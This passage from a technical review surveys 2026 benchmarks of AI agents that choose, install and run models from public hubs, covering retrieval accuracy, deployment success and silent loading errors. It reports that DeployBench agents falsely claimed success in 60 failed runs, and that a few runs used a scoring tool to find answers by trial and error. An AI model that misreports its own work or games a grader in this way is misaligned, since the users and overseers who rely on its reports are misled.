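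*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect on a larger scale. The benchmark simulates online services in 42 fields, such as booking artists or maintaining farm equipment, with 799 to 892 tools in total. A typical task takes about five tool calls. Over six versions of the collection, tools disappear, split or merge. Old and new tools overlap, and some descriptions are incomplete or out of date. An agent therefore has to search a large, untidy catalogue, much as it would on a hub, but it never has to download a model.

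OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, performed best and completed 42.27% of the tasks. On average, its search found 90.36% of the tools that a task needed, but only 19.90% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. Across all nine systems that Qiao and colleagues tested, between 18% and 20% of retrieved tools were relevant. Finding more of the needed tools seemed to help. GPT-5.5 without Codex found 81.08% of them, with nearly the same proportion of irrelevant tools, and completed 31.74% of the tasks.

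In tests with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, Qiao and colleagues then removed irrelevant tools in stages. They first limited the search to the task's own field, which cut the choice from nearly 900 tools to about 20. They then supplied only the tools that the task used in any version, and finally only those that were relevant and currently available. Success and efficiency rose at every stage. Also telling the agent the correct order of calls brought no improvement, so the remaining failures came mainly from using the right tools incorrectly.

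A catalogue builder can imitate the step from 900 tools to 20 by installing a small set of models for a known kind of work. The last step requires knowing in advance which tools each task will need, so nobody can imitate it. A small set helps only when it includes the right tools, as Xu and colleagues' results with the reduced toolset show.

A further experiment by Qiao and colleagues suggests a way to get both benefits. Their management program, STEWARD, gives the agent a short list of tools at the start and can search for more if those prove insufficient during the task. This search raised the success rate by 8.65 points over the initial list alone. It made the agent slightly less efficient on tasks whose shortest solution had become longer in the latest version, but not when STEWARD also supplied written instructions for using the tools. An agent with a fixed catalogue of models could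 likewise start with a few and search the rest only if it needs them, without access to a public hub.

### No hostile publishers

None of these five experiments includes a publisher trying to harm the user. Xu and colleagues' agent searched real repositories, so it might have met a malicious one by chance, but they planted none and scored only whether answers were correct. If a fetched tool had outlined the lake accurately while copying the user's passwords, the agent would have received full marks, and the tool would have passed the execution check and stayed in the collection for later tasks. Qiao and colleagues' faulty descriptions imitate the mistakes of careless publishers, who have no reason to make a bad tool look like the best match.

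A three-task difference on Earth-Bench would mean little if one fetched tool in a thousand stole data. The experiments didn't attack the complete toolset either, so they can't show how many harmful models a catalogue builder would let in. To compare the arrangements fairly, researchers could place the same harmful models on the hub the agent searches and among the candidates for the catalogue. They would then count harmful runs as well as correct answers, and record how many hours the catalogue's builders spent on checking.

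## Benchmarks of choosing a model from a public hub

An agent that fetches models usually has to choose one before running any of the candidates, so it relies on the information the hub displays about them. Several benchmarks measure how well a program can choose from that information, but they use different definitions of a good choice.

### What an agent can read before it runs a model

Most searches start with a task tag, such as "image segmentation", which describes the kind of input and output. Some tags narrow a search far more than others. *HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı et al., 2026) sorted 71,274 Hugging Face models by task, and about half (35,556) were text generators. An accurate tag can still mislead, since models for tumours, roads and lakes may all be tagged "image segmentation".

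The text of the model card is more specific, if the publisher wrote any. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found cards for 993. Of the 926 cards in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code. The study used length only as a filter to find detailed cards, so this count is a rough guide to completeness. Less popular models probably have worse cards. An earlier study, summarised in *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), rated documentation from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least downloaded.

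An agent could write a missing model card from the files in the repository. When Toma and colleagues had a language model do this for 48 well-documented models, just over half of the cards contained no errors. The quality of a card depended strongly on whether the model had a research paper, and obscure models often lack one.

Some model cards include test scores, but each publisher chooses its own tests, and the highest of many reported scores is likely too high for the reasons given earlier.

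Hugging Face shows every model's downloads over the last 30 days and likes since publication. Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two across 66,909 models, so an agent that sorts by likes will often get a different shortlist from one that sorts by downloads. Most models also have too few likes to rank them by: among 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and 300 mebibytes in size, 93% had fewer than two likes.

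Popularity partly reflects presentation. Popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers. A classifier used 31 features of this kind, none of which was a measure of accuracy, to tell popular models from less popular ones. Given one model from the top tenth by downloads and one from the bottom four-fifths, it identified the more popular one 86% of the time. Good documentation may attract users, or publishers of good models may also write good documentation. Download counts may also be faked. Popularity is still some guide to quality. In the experiment by Kahana and colleagues, the popular official version of Llama did much better than a random model from its family.

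Lineage, the record of which model a publisher started from, helps an agent recognise near-copies. It is weak evidence of quality, because fine-tuning can damage a model as well as improve it.

### Liked, named or best

Suppose three models correctly label 95%, 94% and 60% of the pixels in a lake image. A published study of lakes used the 94% model, and the 60% model has the most likes because it is easy to install. An agent that picks the 95% model has made the best choice, but a benchmark whose reference answer is either the most-liked model or the one in the study would mark it wrong.

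The agent's success depends directly only on how accurate the chosen model is on the user's data, and any model that passes the acceptance test will do, even if it isn't the best. To measure this accuracy, a benchmark would run every candidate on labelled data from each task and record how far the chosen model fell short of the best one. That is expensive, so most benchmarks of choosing from a hub use a liked or named model as the reference instead. Their results are still informative when a program picks a model for the wrong kind of task, because such a model will almost certainly fail, but they are much less informative about choices between similar models.

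### HuggingGPT's shortlist

HuggingGPT, the 2023 system in which ChatGPT directed specialist models, chose a model in three steps. It first discarded every model whose task type did not match the planned task. It then ranked the rest by downloads on Hugging Face and kept the top K, with K small enough for their descriptions to fit in the prompt. Finally, ChatGPT received these descriptions with the user's request and the planned task, and picked one model as if answering a multiple-choice question.

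Shen and colleagues justified the ranking by saying that downloads reflect a model's quality "to some extent". ChatGPT could therefore never choose a good model with few downloads, even if its card matched the request well. Language models can now read far longer prompts, so an agent could consider a longer shortlist, though not a whole hub.

Human experts judged HuggingGPT on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, the system resolved 63.08% of the requests, and the experts rated 84.29% of its model selections as rational, meaning that the choice looked sensible to them. Many of the failures must have come from other stages, since the experts rated only 78.47% of the task plans as rational. Shen and colleagues ran only the models that GPT-3.5 selected, so we don't know how often a better one was on the shortlist or had just missed it.

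### Matching requests to named models

APIBench, an early benchmark for this problem, contains 1,645 calls that load models from Hugging Face and two other hubs. Its creators also trained Gorilla, a language model that reads a request, with or without a retrieved model card, and writes the matching call.

Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs*, found that most entries in the data had a name field that was not in the publisher/model form Hugging Face requires, so looking up a model by that field produced "not found" errors. They recovered many of the names from the loading calls and discarded the entries they could not repair.

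Bell and colleagues used the repaired data to build a larger benchmark, CMRBench, which imitates a growing hub in four stages. The first stage contains models from 2023 or earlier, and the last includes models from as late as 2026. Each stage has between 481 and 852 models, and there are over 2,000 in all. At each stage, a program learns from new examples of requests paired with models, and is then tested on requests from every stage so far. The program never runs a model. It scores a point for naming the exact model in the reference answer. Bell and colleagues separately count answers that name a model from the right family (close variants with similar names) or the right domain (such as image segmentation).

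| Method | Exact model | Family | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over model cards | 13.6% | 16.2% | 44.0% |
| Gorilla-style, with only its card collection updated | 6.7% | 10.4% | 43.0% |
| HuggingGPT-style, choosing from a list of domains | – | – | 51.7% |
| Language model fine-tuned on each stage in turn | 28.0% | 34.8% | 64.3% |
| CARvE, rehearsing 10% of old examples | 43.1% | 48.5% | 80.7% |
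| CARvE, retrained from scratch at each stage | 50.4% | 56.4% | 85.7% |

Searching the model cards, which is closest to what a fetching agent does, found the exact model about one time in seven. Retrieved cards could also lower accuracy. A language model trained on all the stages together identified the right model 43.1% of the time from the request alone and 39.9% when it was also given the top search result. This is unsurprising, since the top result is usually the card of a different model.

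CARvE, Bell and colleagues' method, chooses models without reading their cards. It turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers, and learns a vector for each model from examples of requests that the model should handle. It then picks the model whose vector points in the direction most similar to the request's. When new models arrive, it adds vectors for them. To limit forgetting, it also retrains on a sample of old examples and penalises changes to the old vectors. The language model that learned each stage in turn without such measures lost 37.2 points of domain accuracy on earlier stages, while CARvE lost 5.9.

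CARvE cannot sensibly choose a new model until somebody supplies examples of that model in use. An agent that relied on CARvE would therefore in practice have a fixed catalogue with occasional updates, even if it fetched each model from the hub only when needed.

The scores for exact matches are hard to interpret, because nobody tested whether the reference models were the best ones. For the two later stages, a language model read each model's card and wrote about 20 requests for it, and that model became the reference answer. Human reviewers checked 100 of these pairs and gave 64% of them at least 4 out of 5 for how well the model fitted the request. In the second stage, the original data listed several valid models for some requests. Bell and colleagues kept only the one that appeared least often in the data, so a program could name another valid model and get no credit. The later stages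 are easier than a real hub in one way, though, because the new models all had complete cards and ranked among the 25 most downloaded in their domain.

Domain accuracy is more trustworthy, and it suggests an advantage for a small catalogue. If the catalogue has one well-tested model for each domain, the agent only needs to identify the domain, which CARvE did correctly about 81% of the time. When CARvE could name three candidates, at least one was from the right domain in 94.8% of cases. An agent on an open hub must identify the domain and then choose among many models within it, using little more than model cards and popularity. The catalogue's advantage depends on the tested model suiting the user's data, which CMRBench does not measure.

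### Predicting what users like

HuggingBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well a program predicts which models, datasets and demonstration apps users like. It contains 1,065,220 likes that 38,624 users gave to 25,080 of these items. The program is given 60% of each user's likes and has to predict others that are held back. The main score is the share of held-back likes that appear among its top ten suggestions. Bell and colleagues also used the name HuggingBench for the last two stages of CMRBench, which are unrelated to this benchmark.

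Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, reran all eleven published methods and reproduced nearly all of their scores, but found that many of those scores rested on a data error. The benchmark includes four graphs of facts about the items, such as which model is a fine-tuned version of which. In three of the graphs, the item IDs did not match those in the records of likes, so programs attached facts to the wrong items. For two graphs, none of the 25,080 items matched. Each file passed the usual checks on its own, and the error showed up only when Podstawski compared items by name.

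Correcting the graphs improved every method that used them, by 4% to 73%. It also consistently reversed ten of 27 comparisons between combinations of methods and graphs. This is the second widely visible benchmark in the field with faulty identifiers, after APIBench with its broken names. An operator who picks a selection method from a published ranking may be relying on such an error.

Ranking by popularity alone found 3.6% of the held-back likes, and the best published method found 15.8%. Podstawski found 18.6% with a much simpler linear model that used the text about each item and the links between items. The text helped most with items that few people had liked, which a popularity ranking misses. For items with one to four known likes, the share of held-back likes found rose from 0.6% to 3.4%.

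However, the item's type and identifier (the publisher's name and the item's name) worked about as well as the full text. Likes seem to be predictable largely because people are loyal to certain publishers and model families. That helps a website suggest models people will enjoy browsing, but it is weak evidence that an agent could use the same text to find the model that works best on a particular lake.

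Lineage prediction in HuggingBench has a similar shortcut. Programs must identify the base model a publisher started from, and picking the first model named in the card was correct in 54% of 2,055 cases. An agent can use this shortcut too, but a high score may reflect only an ability to read the card.

### Offering several candidates

An agent that can test a few models needs a good shortlist more than a single correct answer. According to *Diversed Model Discovery via Structured Table Discovery* (Dong and Miller, 2026), text search produces poor shortlists because model cards from the same publisher often share a template and wording. The top results may then be five versions of one model, likely with the same faults.

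Their alternative starts with an ordinary search and takes the best-matching card that contains a table, such as a list of benchmark results. It then searches a collection drawn from more than 60,000 cards for related tables, such as ones whose columns line up with the first table's, and returns the models those tables belong to. The shortlist stays on the same subject but includes models from different publishers.

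Dong and Miller compared the methods on 597 requests by counting the distinct pieces of relevant evidence, such as a model's score on a named dataset, in the cards each method returned. Matching tables by their columns did best for lists of one, three and five models. For lists of ten, ordinary search did almost as well.

This score favors cards that contain a lot of information, regardless of the models' quality. One request asked about models that study how many sentences of evidence are needed to extract relationships from a document. A single general language model received 134 pieces of evidence for that request because its card listed results on dozens of benchmarks. The requests were also originally for research papers, and some read oddly after a language model reworded them to ask for models. The experiment supports the idea that tables add variety, but it can't show that the variety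 includes a better model.

Joonbakhsh and colleagues designed HugSelect to show why it suggests each model. It converts a request into weighted criteria, scores every model from 0 to 1 on each, and adds up the weighted scores. For example, the weights might be 0.25 for the right task, 0.25 for a permissive licence, 0.20 for the file format, and 0.15 each for efficiency and reliability. A model that meets the first three criteria and scores 0.8 for efficiency and 0.6 for reliability gets 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.91. The efficiency and reliability scores are each the share of positive comments among the positive and negative ones found online, and HugSelect leaves out a score based on fewer than three. A user can see from the sum why a model ranked first, but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy on the user's data.

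The test of HugSelect used 44 cases from published studies, and the reference answer was the model that each study's researchers had used. HugSelect included that model among its ten suggestions in 27 cases. Claude 3 Opus, used as a plain chatbot, included it in 28, GPT-4 and the search service Perplexity in 23 each, and Gemini Pro in 17. HugSelect's result differed significantly, in the statistical sense, only from Gemini Pro's. These chatbots are well behind current ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an agent could do today.

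Each chatbot's list had little in common with HugSelect's, sharing only 6% to 12% of its suggestions. Perhaps many models would have worked in each case, or perhaps the lists agreed on a few well-known models and differed on the rest. Joonbakhsh and colleagues note that the published choice need not be the best one, but they did not run the models, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

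HugSelect succeeds in 40 of 44 cases when any model from the right family counts. But its LLaMA family alone has 14,789 members, and Kahana and colleagues found that quality varies widely within a family, so identifying the right family still leaves most of the choice to be made.

### Scoring candidates on the task's own data

An agent with some labelled examples can run the candidate models instead of relying on indirect signals. It can directly measure the accuracy of any model that already produces the right kind of output. Other models need fine-tuning first, and fine-tuning every candidate may take too long, so the agent can use a transferability score to quickly estimate how well each one would adapt.

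One such score is LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction. It applies to models that sort inputs into categories, even if their categories differ from the user's. For each example xᵢ, the model gives a probability p(z | xᵢ) to each of its own categories z. The agent first works out how the model's categories relate to the user's labels y:

P(y | z) = (sum of p(z | xᵢ) over examples labelled y) / (sum of p(z | xᵢ) over all examples)

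It then uses this relation to predict the user's labels, and averages the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label yᵢ over all n examples:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ ln [ Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) · p(z | xᵢ) ]

Suppose the user has marked two patches as water and two as land, and a candidate model has only the categories "river" and "field". It gives "river" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the water patches, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the land patches. These add up to 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from the water patches, so P(water | river) = 0.85. Likewise, P(water | field) = 0.15. The first patch is therefore water with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, and the other three get 0.71, 0.71 and 0.78 for their correct labels. The model's score is the average logarithm of these four probabilities, −0.30, and the highest possible score is 0. A model that always gave both categories 0.5 would score ln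 0.5 = −0.69, so the agent should prefer the river model, even though its publisher never mentioned lakes.

LEEP can be badly misleading with few examples. If a model has a thousand categories and confidently puts each of the four patches in a different one, each of those categories appears to predict its patch's label perfectly. The model then gets the top score of 0, even if its categories have nothing to do with water. LEEP also uses only the model's final outputs, so it can underrate a model whose internal features would become useful after fine-tuning.

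None of the 2026 benchmarks described here tested a transferability score, so they can't show whether LEEP would choose better models than a download count would. The best evidence for testing candidates is still the experiment by Kahana and colleagues, who directly measured the accuracy of models that needed no fitting.

A catalogue's builder has more labelled data for computing such scores than a fetching agent does, and more time, because no user is waiting for an answer. But the fetching agent can use examples from the lake the user asked about.

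## Experiments on getting a chosen model to work

An agent that has chosen the right model, such as a good water model for the lake, still has to make it work. A missing library produces an error message, but other problems may not. The agent might scale the inputs wrongly or misread the output, for example by taking category 0 to mean water when the publisher used it for land. The model's final layer, which turns internal features into predictions, may still contain random numbers because nobody has trained it for this task. Weights that don't match the program can sometimes load without an error.

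Human developers have similar trouble. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) lists 178 difficulties they had using pretrained models, 93 of which concerned inputs and outputs.

### Turning a repository into a working service

*MADE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent can get a given model running. Its benchmark, M2ABench, contains 122 public models for text, images, audio, molecules and other data. Starting from the model's repository, the agent has to obtain the weights, install the right software and write a service that other programs can call. It succeeds if the service uses the model's own weights and returns output with the right structure for all five test inputs.

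Liu and colleagues' system, MADE, succeeded with 84 models (68.9%), while two general coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, succeeded with 67 (54.9%) and 30 (24.6%). All three systems used GPT-5.2 as the language model. *ToolRosella* (2026) reports a similar rate for another system, which turned 61.5% of 122 scientific code repositories into callable tools. Those tools helped other agents most on tasks that the agents' fixed toolsets did not cover.

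MADE keeps a record of which components, such as the software environment and the weights, still appear to work. If a later step fails, it can mark an earlier component as faulty and rebuild it. In one case, the agents picked the wrong script for running a model. SWE-agent kept repairing the faulty output, while MADE went back and chose another script. When Liu and colleagues replaced MADE's two cooperating agents with one, successes fell from 84 to 34. They fell to 20 without the step that traces which files the chosen script needs. Both reduced versions did worse than SWE-agent, so the drops probably have more to do with how much MADE's parts depend on one another than with what any coding agent would need.

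MADE could not find or download the weights in 19 of its 38 failures. Liu and colleagues had checked in advance that all the necessary files were available, so MADE probably overlooked many of these weights. Five other failures came from missing packages or modules, four from building the software environment and two from the graphics processor. In the remaining eight, the service did not start properly or did not follow its own input and output format. Liu and colleagues counted each failure under the first problem that stopped the work, and the same models might have failed again later if that problem had been fixed. Of the 103 models that did not fail for lack of weights, MADE got 84 working (82%).

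These scores did not measure accuracy. A water-detection model that labelled every pixel as land would pass if it returned a map in the right format.

Agents also misjudge whether they have finished. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to install 51 pieces of research software, about half of them from machine learning. A hidden test then ran a short version of an experiment from the original paper. The five language models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tests. Of the 181 failed runs, 99 showed no crash, missing package or other general error, and only the task's own test revealed the failure.

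In 60 of the failed runs, the agent stopped by itself and reported success. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex installed AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models, and tested it on a toy model. The test passed, but the agent had never installed a library that the real experiment needed. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five language models, and it reported success in all 12 failed runs that it ended itself.

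### Four gates and what passes them

Peng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SURE-EVAL*, used a staged test for speech models. Each model has to pass four gates in order:

1. The software imports without error.
2. The weights load.
3. The model produces output for a small sample.
4. The output has the required fields and format.

OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, got 12 of 18 models through all four gates on the first attempt. With SURE-EVAL's guidance and staged checks, the same agent got all 18 through. Each model had only one attempt per setup, so part of the difference could be luck.

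A model can pass every gate and still be nearly useless for the task. MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B passed under both arrangements and had a word error rate of 1.5% on clean English recordings, but its character error rate on a standard set of Mandarin recordings was 79.9%. The published results don't show whether the model is weak in Mandarin or was running in an unsuitable language mode. Testing it on a few transcribed Mandarin recordings would have exposed the problem, which the four gates did not detect. Ordinary differences in settings and scoring had much smaller effects. When Peng and colleagues ran three text-to-speech models under common conditions, error rates differed from the published ones by 0.02 to 0.52 percentage points.

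The second gate also has a weakness, because weights can load without being correct. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes how developers converted the weights of a small language model to make a larger one. An early conversion stored some weights under names that the larger model did not use. The loader ignored the mismatch and left the affected parts with random weights. The model still had the right number of weights and could be trained further. A strict loader, which stops if any weight is missing or misnamed, would have prevented this.

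*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an error found at Amazon that strict loading would not have caught. When one training framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 "experts", the sub-networks that share its work. The matrices are square, so their dimensions stayed the same, and every name was correct. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it then fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

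Automatic checks can catch many such errors without labelled data. In *torchtest2* (2026), an execution check missed all three real silent bugs, while the torchtest2 software flagged two as failures and the third as a warning. The software also flagged 86% of 413 faults planted in 29 pretrained models, and none of the healthy models failed. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

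### When the right model is already installed

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents models that were already downloaded and installed. The sandbox held the weights of two to four specialist models, each with a working software environment and a short README linking to its paper and code. The agents had to decide which model to use, if any, and write their own code to run it.

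The experiment had four tasks, and in three of them a specialist model was the right choice. (The fourth, an astronomy quiz, tests whether agents decline a specialist that is weaker than they are.) Wiedmann and colleagues varied five settings:

- **Information:** nothing beyond the task description, the name of the relevant model, instructions for loading and calling it as well, or a full recipe for the task.
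- **Reasoning:** none, reasoning that the agent discards after each step, or reasoning that it keeps.
- **Verification:** four prompts, from no request to check the answer up to an order not to submit without convincing evidence.
- **Time:** 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
- **Language model:** three sizes of Qwen3.5.

This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. Five repeats of each configuration on each of four tasks gave 8,640 main runs.

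The agents rarely failed because they chose the wrong model. On the three tasks below, they ran the correct specialist model in 95% to 99% of runs and each wrong one in at most 1%.

| Task | Hardest step | Runs that finished | Finished runs that failed a low bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating galaxies' redshifts from images | Preparing the input | 76.3% | 53.8% |
| Recognising promoters, DNA regions where gene activity starts | Fine-tuning | 89.3% | 0.5% |
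| Predicting how RNA folds | Converting the output | 61.7% | 8.7% |

Redshift measures how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red, which astronomers use to estimate distance. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. The passing score was 0.25, and the specialist model, AstroCLIP, reached 0.75 when the researchers ran it properly. Only about 35% of all redshift runs both finished and passed.

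AstroCLIP needs images with a particular brightness transformation and cropping. If an agent skips these steps, the model produces almost the same internal description for every galaxy. A predictor built on those descriptions then has little information to distinguish one galaxy from another, but the program still returns 20 plausible-looking numbers.

The share of finished redshift runs below the bar depended heavily on what the agent knew:

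| Information given | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 89.1% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Model's name | 83.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Plus how to load and call it | 76.1% | 71.9% | 65.9% |
| Plus full recipe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row is unsurprising because the recipe contained working code for preparing the images and making the predictions. The third row is more informative because it shows that even when agents knew how to load and call the right model, between 66% and 76% of their finished runs fell below the bar. Without extra information, more time made the average score worse (R² fell from −0.43 to −0.71), perhaps because the agents carried on with a wrong approach.

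Information had a larger effect than language-model size or time on all three tasks. The same was true of Step-3.7-Flash, a language model from another company, but the time limit affected Claude Sonnet 5's scores more than information did. Time might matter less for all of these models if the limits were hours instead of minutes.

Across the four tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some but not all of their five repeats. For RNA folding, the figure was 72%. Close comparisons based on single attempts, such as the one with 18 speech models, are therefore unreliable.

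Asking the agents to verify their work had almost no effect. About three-quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer. The share that compared the answer with some reference rose from 19% with no request to 22% with the strictest prompt. Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two of the language models a tool that scored an answer against the correct one. Comparisons with a reference roughly tripled, and average scores rose on every task, though the runs took longer and cost more. Only 4.4% of runs showed signs of an agent using the tool to search for the right answers by trial and error.

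A real user can't supply such a tool, because it requires the correct answers. The practical substitute is an acceptance test on labelled examples, but the redshift task shows how easily such a test could miss a mistake. The agents had a catalogue of 126,907 other galaxies with known redshifts, but it apparently contained AstroCLIP's outputs instead of the images. An agent could score well on a held-back part of this catalogue and still prepare the 20 new images wrongly. An acceptance test has to start from raw inputs to catch this mistake.

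### Fitting and repair

In the promoter task, the agents had to fit the model to the task. The specialist model, DNABERT-2, has learned general patterns in DNA, but its published weights include no trained layer for recognising promoters. An agent that adds a random layer and doesn't train it will get worthless answers for every sequence. Nearly all finished runs avoided this mistake. Their average score was 0.63, against 0.75 for the researchers' fine-tuned version, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.

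Fitting a large language model can go wrong in less obvious ways. Wen and colleagues checked five such models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. In one case, the framework stored weights with so few digits that rounding erased small updates. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step, 92% stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. In another case, the framework left the end-of-reply marker out of the loss calculation, so training did not teach the model to stop. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the checks for stable training. An agent that watches only the loss would miss problems like these.

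Fine-tuning is also a poor way to fix an earlier mistake. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults that can arise when someone moves a vision model to a new system, such as reversed colour channels or box coordinates in the wrong order. Fine-tuning the faulty models on 200 to 500 labelled images often made them worse. In one image classifier with two adjacent blocks swapped, fine-tuning typically lowered accuracy about twice as much as the fault itself did.

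Diagnosis worked much better. Li and colleagues let Claude Opus 5.5 inspect each model, run it up to 50 times and edit its weights directly, without training. The agent recovered at least 80% of the lost performance in 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 healthy ones unchanged. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where it identified both the type of fault and its location, and in none of the runs where its diagnosis was wrong.

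These agents did far better than those in the redshift task, but they had a stronger language model, labelled images and explicit instructions to judge whether the chosen model was faulty. An agent that assumes its chosen model works may never check it for faults.

The agent overlooked 12 faults, all in models without a reliable record of their normal internal activity. Many vision models store the average and spread of each layer's values during training, and the agent used these statistics to find the first layer where something looked wrong. One of the models, a Vision Transformer, stores none. When Li and colleagues supplied statistics from a healthy copy, repairs rose from 4 of 12 to 8 of 12 and overlooked faults fell from 4 to 0. A catalogue's builder could save these statistics while a model is known to be working, but a fetching agent has only what the publisher provides.

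The builder could also automate much of the diagnosis. Li and colleagues wrote a script after seeing the agent's solutions, and it repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with the agent's 33. But on five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired only four, so a script is mainly useful for faults someone has already seen.

### When weights and code drift apart

Publishers often keep a model's weights on Hugging Face and its code on GitHub, and may update one without the other. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the change histories of 325 families of language models, with 904 variants on Hugging Face. Activity on Hugging Face followed changes on GitHub by an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped little,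 and one site often went quiet while work continued on the other.

A model's Hugging Face repository can fall behind its GitHub repository. For example, one Indonesian language model's Hugging Face repository had no updates between 23 June and 22 September 2020, while its GitHub repository received a new training script, corrected model names and changes to the base model in the code. The publisher later copied only some of these changes to Hugging Face.

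The study compared only the timing of changes, so it can't show how often drift breaks a model. Some of the late changes may have just corrected spelling. Still, an agent that takes weights from one site and the newest code from the other could combine versions that nobody has run together. Pinning both versions makes the combination repeatable but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

Drift also affects the software that training frameworks depend on. Wen and colleagues traced 27 of their 61 problems to these components, which other teams release on their own schedules. A fixed catalogue avoids such problems by keeping the software combination its builder tested, but it misses later fixes.

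Even a tested combination may not work on other hardware. *AgentDP* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the common programs it examined for running models on small devices supported every operation in Mask R-CNN, a widely used image model. A catalogue tested on a server may therefore need retesting on a drone or field camera.

### What installing models in advance prevents

A fixed catalogue removes most of the failures that occur before a model first runs, because its builder has already dealt with them or left the model out. A catalogue would have prevented at least the 19 cases in which MADE could not obtain the weights. Whether it also prevents silent loading errors depends on how the builder tested the models. Testing accuracy would probably have exposed the scrambled matrices in gpt-oss-20b, but checking only that the model runs would not.

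The catalogue does much less to prevent mistakes in preparing new data, fitting the model and reading its output. Wiedmann and colleagues' sandbox was in effect a small fixed catalogue, and more than half of the finished redshift runs still failed. To prevent those failures, a builder would have to store each model with tested code for preparing its inputs and converting its outputs. That code works only for the kind of data the builder had in mind. If the lake images use a different brightness scale, the stored code may fail silently, just as the agent's own code can.

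A fetching agent can use the same kind of code if the publisher supplies it. It can also save code it has written, as RemoteEvolver does, but if it checks only that the code runs, a scaling mistake would carry over into later tasks. Wiedmann and colleagues did not test agents that had to download and install the models themselves, so the size of the catalogue's advantage on these tasks is unknown.

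## Tests in which no suitable model is available

An agent that loads and runs models correctly will still give poor answers if none of the available models suits the task. To abstain, it must first notice that none is suitable, which is easier in some situations than others.

### Four ways to lack a suitable model

An agent that has to outline a salty lake in a desert may lack a suitable model for several reasons. There may be no adequate model anywhere, or there may be one on a hub but not in the catalogue. The agent's search may miss a model within its reach, perhaps because the publisher described it as a model for "playa flooding". The agent may also find a specialist model that does worse on the task than the agent would without it.

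| Situation | What a fetching agent sees | What an agent with a fixed catalogue sees |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate model exists | Search results for related tasks | A list with nothing for this task |
| One exists, but not in the catalogue | The right model, if the search works | A list with nothing for this task |
| One is within reach, but the search misses it | Search results for related tasks | Unlikely with a short list |
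| The specialist is worse than the agent's own answer | A relevant model with an encouraging card | A relevant model that somebody chose to install |

A search that ranks models by similarity always returns results, even when no model fits the task. If the hub has no model for salty lakes, the agent still gets a page of results, perhaps for rivers and snow, in the same format as a good match. An agent limited to a list of forty models can read the whole list and see that it contains no water model. The agent can't tell from the list whether a better model exists elsewhere, but it doesn't need to know that to abstain, because it couldn't fetch one anyway.

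This advantage probably shrinks as the list grows. *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six small language models with fixed lists of 5 to 3,000 functions. A call passed if it named a listed function, filled in the right fields and used values the request supported. Across three datasets, the average pass rate was 63% to 65% with lists of up to 50 functions and 9% to 24% with lists of 100 or more. With longer lists, more calls failed because the model named no function or one that wasn't on the list. Stronger language models would presumably do better.

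An empty search result can also mislead. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined online data services that can return zero rows, with no error message, when an agent filters by a term outside the service's vocabulary. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agent tried other terms in only 11 of these, without success (for example, "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity"). Most answers were suitably cautious, but in 9 of 10 such runs one language model stated that nothing existed. An agent that filters a hub by a guessed task tag could make the same mistake, and a list of valid tags would help prevent it.

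### Agents that used a weaker specialist

The clearest evidence on weak specialists comes from Wiedmann and colleagues, whose agents had a few specialist models installed in a sandbox. One task had 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The language model that controlled the agent answered 96.7% correctly by itself, while the installed specialist, AstroSage-8B, answered 67.1% correctly. The agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%, or about 43 fewer correct answers than the language model alone.

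The agents did this even when their instructions didn't mention AstroSage. Detailed instructions for running it made matters worse:

| Information given | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 69.9% |
| Specialist's name | 71.2% |
| Plus how to load and call it | 71.0% |
| Plus full recipe | 61.7% |

Larger language models raised the average only a little, from 62.6% with the smallest Qwen model to 71.5% with the largest. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 67.9%.

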